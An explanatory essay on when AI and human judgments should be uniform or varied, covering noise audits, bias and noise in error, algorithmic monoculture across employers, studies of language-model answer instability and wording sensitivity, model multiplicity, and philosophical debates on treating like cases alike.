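# When AI judgments should be uniform and when they should differ

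## What uniform judgment means and what is in dispute

Employers screen applicants, banks price loans, welfare offices assess claims and courts set bail. These institutions have usually divided the work among many people, who apply the same rules in different ways. A single AI system can now do much of this work and apply one standard to every case. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether that is an improvement, partly because they mean different things by uniformity.

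Edith Cowan University, in Western Australia, receives about 70,000 admission applications a year. According to iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process*, its new system uses the course requirements, application form, uploaded documents and university records to produce a recommendation with reasons. Experienced staff review the uncertain and complex cases. The university wants the system to make offers without human involvement, but has set no date.

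If a university's AI system judged every application uniformly, two applicants with the same record would no longer receive different answers because one file happened to reach a generous assessor. But if the system misread one kind of foreign certificate, it would misread it for everyone who holds one, with no generous assessor to get some cases right by accident. A rejected applicant could try another university, but would face the same error if that university had bought the same system. How uniform to make judgments within one institution is therefore a separate choice from how uniform to make them across all the institutions a person might turn to.

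### Consistency, noise and bias

Consistency means giving the same judgment to cases that are the same in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on what the decision is for. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, take this point from the legal scholar Peter Westen and illustrate it with a short woman and a tall man who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike for the purposes of a widget factory but not for those of a men's basketball team. A system's purpose therefore has to be settled before anyone can check it for consistency.

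Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a global financial firm. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the two offices gave very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

Bias is average error in one direction, and it remains when all the noise is gone. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* illustrates the difference with criminal sentences. If judges give one month, one year and seven years for the same crime, the court system is noisy. If they consistently punish certain crimes too harshly, it is biased, and a system can easily be both. In a blog post on Kahneman's work, Collins compares a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy, which is biased, with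 one that gives a new number at every weighing, which is noisy. He adds that a biased judgment with little noise is always wrong, whereas a biased and noisy one is occasionally right by luck. Removing noise from a biased process therefore also removes the correct judgments that some people would have received by luck.

### Consistency over time, agreement and correctness

People who praise AI for its consistency often conflate three properties: that one decider stays the same over time, that several deciders agree with each other, and that their judgments are correct. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes them. Two identical applicants can get different answers because a single official's judgments drift from one month to the next, or because an office divides its cases among officials who are each steady but differ from one another. And a coach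 who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is consistent, but on a criterion that has nothing to do with winning races.

The table takes an invented applicant who deserves an offer. Two assessors read the file in March and read it again in June.

| Assessor A (March, June) | Assessor B (March, June) | Is each steady over time? | Do they agree? | Are they correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
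| offer, offer | reject, reject | yes | no | only A |
| offer, reject | offer, reject | no | yes | only in March |
| reject, reject | reject, reject | yes | yes | no |
| offer, offer | offer, offer | yes | yes | yes |

Replacing both assessors with one unchanging system rules out the first two rows, but the result could still be either the third or the fourth. The second row seems odd for human assessors, but it can occur when two offices rely on the same outside model. If the vendor changes the model in April, both offices' judgments change while still agreeing with each other.

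Creel and Hellman point out that if a tool wrongly rejects one person, the principle of treating like cases alike requires it to wrongly reject similar people too. The textbook chapter gives a real example of a rule failing even though the software applied it faithfully. An automated system decided who qualified for a state-provided caregiver, and its form included a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one client had none because the client was an amputee.

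### Three employers and one evaluator

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the term to cover systems built in similar ways. The wider sense is more useful, since few firms run identical software. Polyculture is the opposite, where different decision-makers use different evaluators.

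In a hypothetical labour market, three employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the employers judge independently, so that one verdict doesn't help predict another, the share of applicants rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If they share one evaluator, anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all three, so the share is 40%.

Each of the three employers still passes 60 of every 100 applicants, so there are 180 passes under either arrangement. When the employers judge independently, about 94 applicants get at least one pass. When they share an evaluator, the same 60 applicants pass all three and the other 40 get no passes.

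Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same people get the same result from different deciders. Bommasani and colleagues measure it for bad results by dividing the observed rate of failing with every decider by the rate expected if the deciders were independent, called the independence baseline. In the example, the ratio is 40 to 6.4, or 6.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance. Evaluators have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than independent evaluators would.

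The example raises the question of exclusion, but it is easy to read too much into it. Hiring managers at different firms often want the same things and share the same prejudices, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so the true rate without shared software would probably be well above 6.4%. A high rate also does not prove a mistake, because some people should be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. If 40 applicants in 100 cannot do the job, three flawless employers working separately will also reject those same 40.

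Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that using a fixed pass mark implies more jobs under polyculture. In the example, hiring everyone who passes somewhere takes about 94 jobs with independent judgment and 60 with the shared evaluator. If each employer instead has 20 jobs and hires down its ranking until they are filled, 60 people get work and 40 do not, whether or not the rankings match, though which 40 miss out may change. A shared evaluator therefore leaves more people without an interview, since one applicant can attend all three, but it need not leave more people without a job, since each applicant can take only one.

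Systemic rejection means being turned down by every decider one applied to. It can lead to systemic exclusion, which means ending up without the good one sought, such as any job or any loan, because of those rejections. The three-employer arithmetic concerns systemic rejection at a fixed pass mark. Whether exclusion follows also depends on how many places exist and who fills them.

### The case for uniformity and the case for variety

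The argument for uniformity starts from the idea that outcomes should not depend on luck. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) summarises the view of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of Kahneman's co-authors on noise, that the legal system resembles a lottery when outcomes depend partly on which judge draws the case. Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) also argues that algorithms are likely to improve accuracy across a wide range of settings because they reduce bias as well as noise. In Conversable Economist's *the benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), an economist writes that if someone he loved faced a bail decision and he did not know who the judge would be, he would rather an algorithm made it.

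Uniformity also makes faults easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that when one algorithm's ranking determines every outcome, an auditor checking for discrimination knows to examine that algorithm, whereas under polyculture outcomes depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

Supporters such as Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, accept that algorithms can encode or perpetuate discrimination, either through their inputs or through what their designers ask them to predict. An algorithm that applies a fixed rule removes noise almost by construction, but whether it also reduces bias has to be tested for each system.

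The argument for variety is that a mistake does more harm when every decision-maker repeats it. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this wrongs nobody, because an employer has no general duty to pursue its own interests efficiently and the rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. They object when one system replaces a thousand managers who each had different quirks. The same person then loses a large part of the opportunities in a whole sector, for a reason that may serve no one. In their view, this harm can persist even in a system that passes the standard tests of fairness between groups, since it may keep misjudging the same individuals while its group averages look fine.

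Model multiplicity strengthens this argument. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that, for many tasks, developers could build several models that are equally accurate overall but produce different decisions about particular people. When a whole sector uses the same one, some applicants are rejected everywhere even though an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

Hedden and Raghavan are the most thorough critics of this position. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its opponents suppose, but grant that separate evaluators can gather more information between them than one evaluator of similar quality. Their remedy, at least in principle, is an ensemble, which is a single evaluator that combines the outputs of several others, for instance by averaging their scores. If every employer uses the same ensemble, that is still a monoculture, though it combines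 several evaluations. They doubt that building one is always practical, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, so their conclusion does not extend to every important decision.

The two camps are largely concerned with different settings. Sunstein's lottery takes place within one court system, among officials who are supposed to be interchangeable, while Creel and Hellman worry about separate employers and lenders, which were never meant to be interchangeable. A bank could make its own loan officers' decisions uniform without reducing the variety between banks.

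That way out is not available when a public body has a monopoly, because claimants cannot go elsewhere. The agency behind Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme has promised planning that is "fairer, more consistent and easier for participants". *The Guardian* then reported an internal briefing suggesting that computers would generate plans which staff could not amend. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* describes a mother who fears what this will mean for her son, who has juvenile Huntington's disease. The agency says that trained staff will always approve the plans. Both sides could accept the aim of consistency and still disagree about whether the system will take account of what makes his case different.

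Repeated mistakes have also happened in practice. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports an inspector general's finding that about 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters at the US Department of Veterans Affairs left out favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. A careless clerk would have needed many years to make that many errors. The automation may not have been AI, and officials say that trained employees decide every disability claim.

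### What AI changes

Standard forms and credit scores made judgments more alike long before AI. AI makes the choice between uniform and differing judgments more pressing, because decision-makers who believe they are acting separately may be relying on the same AI system.

Some of this is ordinary market concentration. Most organisations cannot build their own systems, so they buy from the same suppliers. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same candidate screener, HireVue. Buying from different suppliers may not help much if those suppliers trained their systems on the same data. Creel and Hellman point to clinical deep learning, where the patient groups came disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or nothing from the other 47 states.

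Shared foundation models are a newer way that outcomes may become more alike. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, so different products may use the same one. Early evidence of this effect was mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how developers adapted it. They studied models that are now several generations old, so their result is best treated as historical evidence.

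In the extreme case, a thousand firms put the same question to identical copies of a commercial language model and in effect have one adviser, even if none of them knows about the others. People who notice that they are all doing the same thing can choose to differ, and language models may be worse at this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people playing coordination games made more varied choices when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

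A common source does not make everything alike, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined entries to data-science contests and found that AI coding assistants seemed to standardise style and small conventions, such as the arbitrary choice of 42 as the seed for random draws, while overall approaches to the problems stayed diverse. The paper warns that this kind of uniformity can be unobjectionable in ordinary conditions and still expose everyone to the same blind spot.

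Meanwhile, institutions are making the choice, often when they buy AI systems. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office told federal agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

Anyone deciding how uniform a given kind of judgment should be, or assessing someone else's decision, has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

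1. How much do the present deciders, human or AI, vary on the same case?
2. Is that variation unjust, or does some of it reflect legitimate differences?
3. Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?
4. Who ends up rejected everywhere, and does that wrong them?
5. What does a shared evaluator do to the overall quality of decisions?
6. Which failures would spread because everyone relies on one judgment?
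7. Which parts of the decision should be the same everywhere?
8. Where does variation protect people, and how can an institution build it in?

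## Measuring how much people and AI systems vary on the same case

An institution's records rarely show how much its decision-makers would differ on the same case, because each case normally gets only one judgment. A bank's files record what one loan officer decided about an applicant, but not what another officer would have decided. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose collecting these missing judgments through a "noise audit," in which several people judge the same cases.

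### How a noise audit works

The audit is a planned experiment inside the institution:

1. A team that includes experts in the work writes several realistic cases, each with the documents a decider would normally see.
2. Executives write down how much variation they expect, to compare with the result later.
3. Every decider judges every case alone.
4. The team measures how far the judgments of each case spread, and works out where the spread comes from.

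The third step is easy to spoil. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that people in a meeting drift towards the boss's estimate if the boss speaks first. Kahneman adds that companies' case conferences would make ideal audits if everyone judged the material separately beforehand, but usually one person prepares the case and the others start from that person's view.

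The team can measure variation without knowing the right answers. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, even if the team doesn't know which.

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a guide that follows the book's appendix, splits noise by source. Level noise is a difference in general severity, as when one underwriter quotes more than another on average. Pattern noise is a difference in how deciders respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one decider over time, caused by mood, fatigue or other things that have little to do with the case. The guide counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but separating them is useful here. In this invented example, two underwriters price the same two policies in March and again in June. Prices are in hundreds of dollars.

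| | Flat (March, June) | Restaurant (March, June) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 9, 11 | 19, 21 | 15 |
| Underwriter B | 15, 17 | 17, 19 | 17 |
| Both | 13 | 19 | 16 |

A's and B's average quotes are each 1 away from the overall average of 16, so the squared level noise is 1. If they differed only in general severity, A would average 12 for the flat and B would average 14. They actually average 10 and 16, each 2 off, and for the restaurant each is 2 off in the opposite direction. The squared pattern noise is therefore 4. Each underwriter's quotes for a policy also fall 1 either side of their own average for it, so the squared occasion noise is 1. The total is 6, which is the average of the variance of the four flat quotes (10) and the variance of the four restaurant quotes (2).

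If everyone judges each case only once, the team can't separate occasion noise from lasting differences in pattern. It has to show people the same case again, once enough time has passed that they won't recognise it.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively estimate that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, and that occasion noise is often a small share of the total. They think asylum decisions are an exception, where most of the noise almost certainly comes from some adjudicators being more generous than others.

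The split helps predict what AI would change. Replacing A and B with one system removes their differences in level and pattern. But the system will have a pattern of its own. If it overprices restaurants, it will overprice all of them, and what was noise among several underwriters becomes bias against restaurants. Whether occasion noise disappears depends on the kind of system.

### How bias and noise add up to error

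When the right answer is known, one formula connects the two kinds of error:

**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the judgments and the right answer. Bias is the average judgment minus the right answer. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise squared is their variance.

Suppose five underwriters quote 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17 for a case whose right price is 10. The average quote is 12, so the bias is 2. The quotes differ from their average by −4, −3, 0, 2 and 5. The squares of these differences add up to 54, and dividing by five gives a noise variance of 10.8. The formula gives an error of 4 + 10.8 = 14.8. Calculating the error directly gives the same result, because the quotes differ from the right price by −2, −1, 2, 4 and 7, and the squares of these differences average 14.8.

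| Who sets the price | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five underwriters | 4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| A rule that always says 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A rule that always says 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The rule that always sets the price at 12 has the same bias as the underwriters and removes nearly three quarters of the error. The rule that always sets it at 14 is just as consistent but has more error than the underwriters. In this example, a fixed rule is an improvement only if its price is within about 3.8 of the right one. To tell whether a consistent system would do better than its staff, an institution therefore needs to estimate the system's bias as well as how noisy its staff are.

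The comparison also depends on squaring the errors, which makes large errors count for much more than small ones. A rule that sets every quote at 13.5 has a squared error of 12.25, lower than the underwriters' 14.8. But it is off by 3.5 every time, while the underwriters are off by 3.2 on average. Squaring makes sense if a quote that is far off does disproportionate damage. If the harm is proportional to the error, the rule does slightly more harm than the underwriters' quotes.

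Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that reducing noise will almost certainly also reduce bias, because procedures that make people examine a problem in parts stop them from jumping to conclusions. That is plausible for people following careful procedures, but it is no reason to expect a fixed model to be less biased than the staff it replaces.

### What studies of people have found

In the best-known audit, at an insurance company, the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%, and the median difference between claims adjusters' assessments of identical claims was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. In a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, the median estimate of how much expert judgments would vary was 10%.

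Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes how Kahneman and his colleagues calculated such percentages in earlier audits of two financial firms. If one employee values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the noise index for that pair is the $400 gap divided by their $800 average, or 50%. The researchers averaged the index over all pairs and got 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise* reports that the insurance audit included 48 underwriters, and gives $9,500 and $16,700 as an example of two premiums for one risk, which are 55% apart by the same calculation. The index measures how far apart two employees' judgments are, so this doesn't mean that either underwriter is 55% wrong.

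Sibony describes a similar exercise at an investment firm, where the analysts all valued one company from the same accounts. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, although the analysts were supposed to be using the same methods.

The book collects some of the older evidence from medicine and law. Two psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 state hospital patients agreed on the illness in only half of the cases. In another study, 208 criminal judges recommended punishments for the same 16 invented cases and were unanimous about imprisonment in only three. In one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

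Invented cases let researchers hold every detail fixed, but the judges know that nobody will go to prison. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) instead compares real bail decisions, matching each with a similar case before the same judge and a similar case before a different judge. Most judges matched their own decision 60% to 80% of the time, while agreement between judges was only slightly better than random guessing. Because similar cases are not identical, some of the apparent inconsistency could be a response to real differences that a judge saw in court but the data leave out. If the matches were about equally close in both comparisons, those differences are less likely to explain why judges agreed with themselves more than with each other, which suggests that who the judge is matters a good deal.

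Agreement rates like these also need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who decide bail by tossing a coin will agree half of the time. Two psychiatrists choosing at random among many illnesses would agree much less often, so the 50% agreement found among real psychiatrists is better than it looks beside the bail figures, though still poor for a diagnosis.

### The main criticism of the noise literature

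Critics mostly object to efforts to reduce noise, especially by handing judgment to rules or algorithms. They argue that this dehumanises the people concerned and can lead to discrimination. A related worry is that an audit counts every disagreement the same way, whether one decider was careless or both had good reasons for weighing a hard case differently.

Sibony replies that noise means *unwanted* variability, and that variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. The book excludes matters of taste, such as film reviews. It also argues that the goal should not always be zero noise, since strict rules can cost too much, remove flexibility and ignore information that individual decision-makers have. It suggests looser standards where rules would be too rigid.

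The reply works well for the insurer, which wants its underwriters to be interchangeable and loses money when they aren't. It is weaker for criminal sentences, where people disagree about which variation is unwanted, and an audit that measures how much judges differ can't settle that disagreement.

### Giving an AI system the same case again

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms "will eliminate the noise", and that a machine produces the same judgments as long as the algorithm doesn't change. That is true of a fixed scoring formula, but often not of large language models, which generate an answer piece by piece and usually choose each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely piece.

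Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models answer consistently when the temperature is set to zero. They took 500 US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented, and used OpenAI's o1 model to summarise the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three models each question 20 times, using identical text. They classed a model as unstable on a question if it named different winners in different runs.

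Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The companies keep the workings of these models private, so the cause is uncertain. Different servers may do the arithmetic slightly differently or in a different order, and these small discrepancies could change the answer in a close case.

These percentages overstate how much instability one litigant would notice. A model that names the same winner in 19 runs out of 20 counts as unstable, but two of those runs chosen at random would disagree only 10% of the time. With a 14 to 6 split, they would disagree 44% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had disproportionately many questions on which they were only just unstable. The percentages also depend on the number of runs. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the minority answer, both answers will appear about 64% of the time in 20 runs, but less than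 10% of the time in two. An auditor should therefore report the chance that two runs disagree, which doesn't depend on the number of runs.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Human judges who disagree can offer the same defence, but it's harder to accept when the only difference is that the model was run again.

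The study also shows that a model can be consistent without being very accurate. Claude 3.5 named the same winner in all 20 runs on 89% of the questions, but its answers matched the court's decision only 53% of the time. The cases were hard enough to divide the judges, so a high score was unlikely. All three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still good for testing current systems.

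### Changing the wording and leaving the facts alone

Repeating identical text is an easy test, because real applicants and doctors describe the same facts in different words. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) rewrote 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, such as by swapping clinical terms for everyday ones, expanding abbreviations or reordering sentences. It is hard to make sure that rewording preserves the meaning, since many automatic checks rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar. The researchers screened the 2,000 rewordings with language models trained to detect whether one sentence implies another, then with two AI reviewers and a clinician, and kept 1,761.

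They tested 16 small open models, taking each model's most probable answer so that random sampling played no part. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. On 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. The two measures can be very different for the same model. On one set of questions, only 7% of rewordings changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer, but 20% of the questions had at least one rewording that changed whether its answer was correct.

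Higher accuracy did not guarantee stability. A biomedical version of Qwen3 had the best accuracy on the harder set, at 72%, but it also did worst on this test. Whether it answered correctly depended on the wording in 37% of the questions. The models' confidence was a poor warning sign because it often barely changed when their answers did.

The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran every model in compressed form. Without compression, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 3% of rewordings instead of 7%. So the results show what can go wrong with cheap models that a hospital might run on its own machines, and probably exaggerate the problem for the largest models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found a similar gap between models when it added informal spelling and style to texts that AI judges assessed. Any single type of alteration changed about 2%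 of a GPT model's decisions, whereas colloquial style changed 12% of a Llama model's.

Models are also sensitive to wording outside medicine. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found their answers frequently depended on the exact phrasing. Models that failed on one version often succeeded on another, which suggests they had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it reliably. An earlier test, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), used an original question and five paraphrases, and only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer for all six.

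In hiring, the order of the résumés can matter as well as their wording. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four language models pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second. An employer can avoid this by having the model score each résumé separately and then comparing the scores, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does. That study rewrites résumés without changing the competence they describe and counts how often the decision flips. It notes that a flip is a sign of instability but not necessarily of error, because the new decision may be correct.

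The auditor should also record whether everyday wording helps or hurts the patient in each case. If the effect goes both ways, the variation is noise. If everyday wording usually hurts patients, the system is biased against people who don't know the clinical terms, and averaging many runs won't correct that.

### Changes of version

An AI vendor can replace a model without its customers noticing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists these silent updates among the reasons a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and recommends specifying an exact version through the vendor's programming interface instead of using its website. It also warns about caching, where the vendor stores an earlier answer and returns it when the prompt is repeated. An auditor who overlooks caching may count one answer twenty times and conclude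 that the model is perfectly stable.

An institution can audit an update to an AI system by running the same past cases through the old and new versions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, two runs of the old version disagree on 30, while the old and new versions disagree on 90. Roughly 60 of those 90 changes come from the update, and the rest from run-to-run variation. If 45 applicants go from rejection to acceptance and 45 go the other way, the acceptance rate stays the same, so a manager who watches only that rate will miss the change.

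Pass marks also need checking. *Can AI Judge You?* compared models' scores with their own yes-or-no recommendations, and the cutoff that best separated yes from no ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 depending on the model. An employer that shortlists everyone above 60 could unintentionally become much stricter or more lenient by switching models.

### Equally good models that disagree

A model can pass all these tests and still have reached its decision about a particular person by luck. Suppose two models are each right about 90 of 100 applicants. They could be wrong about the same ten and never disagree, or have no errors in common and disagree about 20. Disagreement between equally accurate models is called model multiplicity, and it can't be detected from their accuracy alone.

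Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, explain why developers can end up with different models for the same task. Developers make different choices about data, features and model type. Even when they make the same choices, training usually involves random numbers, and a different starting number, or seed, can produce a different model. Researchers call the collection of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of a murder. Formally, if the best model found has an error of L on the training or validation data, the set contains every model of the same type with an error of at most L + ε on the same data, where ε is a small tolerance the researcher chooses.

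Running the chosen model again won't reveal the problem, because the random step took place in training. The auditor has to train several models, changing only the seed or the sample of data, and count the people whose results differ between models. An organisation that rents a commercial language model can't do this for the underlying model, but it can for any part it trains itself.

Jain and colleagues add that there may be far more equally good decisions than the differences between models suggest. An employer with ten jobs and 25 qualified applicants has more than 3.2 million ways to fill them with qualified people. But if every model learns from data that make some qualified people look risky, they may all reject the same people. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a rejection was deserved.

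Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use disagreement among models to decide which cases to send to a human expert. They combine several equally accurate models and refer a case when the combined prediction is close or when small changes to the input shift the individual models' answers. In their experiments, this let substantially fewer wrong predictions through unchecked than the same kind of check on a single model, but experts had moderately more cases to review.

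### Comparing AI systems with people

Several studies compare human and AI variation, but they don't always measure the same kind of variation in both. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language models grading other models' answers repeated their own verdict 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. It compares this self-agreement with figures of 81% and 66% from earlier work, which measure agreement between different people. Agreement between different models is a closer match to those figures, and it was 76%. This is between the two human figures, so on this evidence the models as a group were no more consistent than people.

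*BenGER* (2026) compared graders of answers to German legal problems. Human reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 raw points apart on average. GPT-5.4-mini's mark differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, so that mark would not have been unusual among theirs.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports something similar for legal questions put to a crowd. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the crowd's average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Replacing the crowd with either model would still change the average answer. People's deviations from the crowd's average cancel out by definition, but if GPT-4.1 answered every time, its deviation on each question would remain, and the average answer would move by about 20 points.

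AI graders can also agree with each other while differing from people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three language models graded how comprehensively AI systems had reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.09 among the people and 0.41 among the models. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The models' greater agreement is therefore not evidence that they graded well, though the weak correlations don't prove that they graded badly either, because the people agreed too little for their consensus to be a reliable standard.

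An institution considering an AI system can avoid most of these mismatches by giving its staff and the system the same cases and measuring both the same way. It should record how often two employees disagree, how often one employee disagrees with their own earlier judgment, and how often two runs of the system disagree, with the original wording and with a faithful rewording. Where it can establish the right answers, it should also measure the bias of the staff and of the system.

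## Deciding whether the variation is unjust

A noise audit can show that two judges would sentence the same burglar differently, but not whether the difference is unjust. To judge that, an institution needs a reason why people in the same position should get the same result, and a way to decide who is in the same position.

### Treating like cases alike

The usual reason for calling variation unjust goes back to Aristotle, who held that justice means treating equals equally, and unequals unequally in proportion to their differences. In the *Politics*, he argues that the best flutes should go to the best players, not to people of higher birth.

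The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), thought the principle of treating like cases alike was central to justice but incomplete, because it doesn't settle which resemblances between people matter. This is less of a problem for an official who applies an existing rule. A judge applying a statute against theft knows what to look for, and one who lets off a friend has plainly departed from the statute. It is harder to decide whether the statute is based on the right features.

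Westen, the legal scholar whom Creel and Hellman draw on, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that once someone has supplied the missing standard, the principle adds nothing. Suppose a welfare office must provide a carer to anyone who cannot wash without help. Ana and Ben both qualify, but only Ana gets a carer. Ben can complain that the rule entitles him to one without mentioning Ana. Westen also thought that talk of equality causes confusion, and Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes his conclusion that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm."

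Other legal scholars accepted part of this. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, agrees that at least some constitutional decisions about equality make sense only in light of values other than equality. *In Defense of Equality* replies that Westen proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. It argues that people still need the idea because they have no other concept for recognizing that treating people differently matters at all. *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* points out that Westen's claim is absolute, so a single counterexample would defeat it.

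Suppose an official may waive a late fee but never has to. She waives it for Ana and refuses Ben, whose circumstances are identical. Ben had no right to a waiver, so his complaint seems to depend entirely on what happened to Ana. Westen could answer that Ben has a right not to be treated arbitrarily, and that this right explains the case without appealing to equality. But nobody could tell that the refusal was arbitrary without comparing the two cases, so that answer seems to rely on equality after all.

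Kenneth Winston (1974), David Strauss (2002) and Andrei Marmor (2005) each wrote a paper on whether, or why, officials must treat like cases alike. The fee example suggests that this duty matters most when other reasons don't settle the answer. If only one answer is correct, an official who gets every case right will be consistent without trying. But if the law and the facts support anything from 10 to 14 months in prison, a judge could give one defendant 10 months and another with an identical case 14 months without making a mistake in either case. Consistency still has some value here because it lets people predict what will happen to them and leaves officials less room for favouritism.

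Westen's argument matters in practice even if he was wrong to call equality empty. An AI vendor who promises to treat equal cases equally has already decided which features make cases equal, perhaps just by choosing the boxes on a form.

### Is the person with the longer sentence wronged?

In *Noncomparative Justice* (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two ways of working out what a person is due. In noncomparative justice, the answer depends only on the person, so an innocent defendant should go free whatever happens to other defendants. Comparative justice requires comparing the person with others, as when a parent divides a cake or a jury awards a prize.

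Suppose two people commit the same crime and each deserves a year in prison. One gets a year and the other gets six months. By the noncomparative standard, the person who got a year has no complaint, because he got what he deserved. The error was in the other person's sentence, which was too short. By the comparative standard, the person who got a year does have a complaint, because the state punished him twice as harshly as someone who deserved the same and cannot give him a reason for it.

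The strength of the complaint seems to depend on why the other person got less. If a clerk mistyped the sentence, the second offender was lucky, and it is hard to see how that wrongs the first. If the judge was lenient because the second offender was white, the court has treated the first as worth less, which is an insult even though he deserved his year. Sentences that depend on which judge was free that morning fall somewhere in between. Nobody meant any disrespect, but the court chose a system in which the rota can add months to someone's sentence.

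The right remedy also depends on which of the two standards is applied. Cutting the first sentence to six months would make the two sentences equal, but both people would then serve less than they deserve. An AI system that gave each of them two years would also treat them equally, but it would wrong both. So an institution that replaces noisy officials with a uniform system may resolve comparative complaints but create noncomparative ones, which are harder to notice because nobody fares better than anyone else.

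### Rules, standards and the features no rule foresaw

Institutions that want more consistency usually replace standards with rules. The standard "Drive at a reasonable speed" leaves the driver and the court to work out what is reasonable, while the rule "Do not exceed 55 miles an hour" settles most of the question in advance. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes rules as "predictable but rigid" and standards as "flexible but fuzzy". A rule will be wrong in some cases that its authors didn't think of, such as when a driver is taking a dying passenger to hospital.

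Aristotle, too, wrote that general laws can't cover every case correctly, so a judge must sometimes decide as the lawmaker would have if present. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

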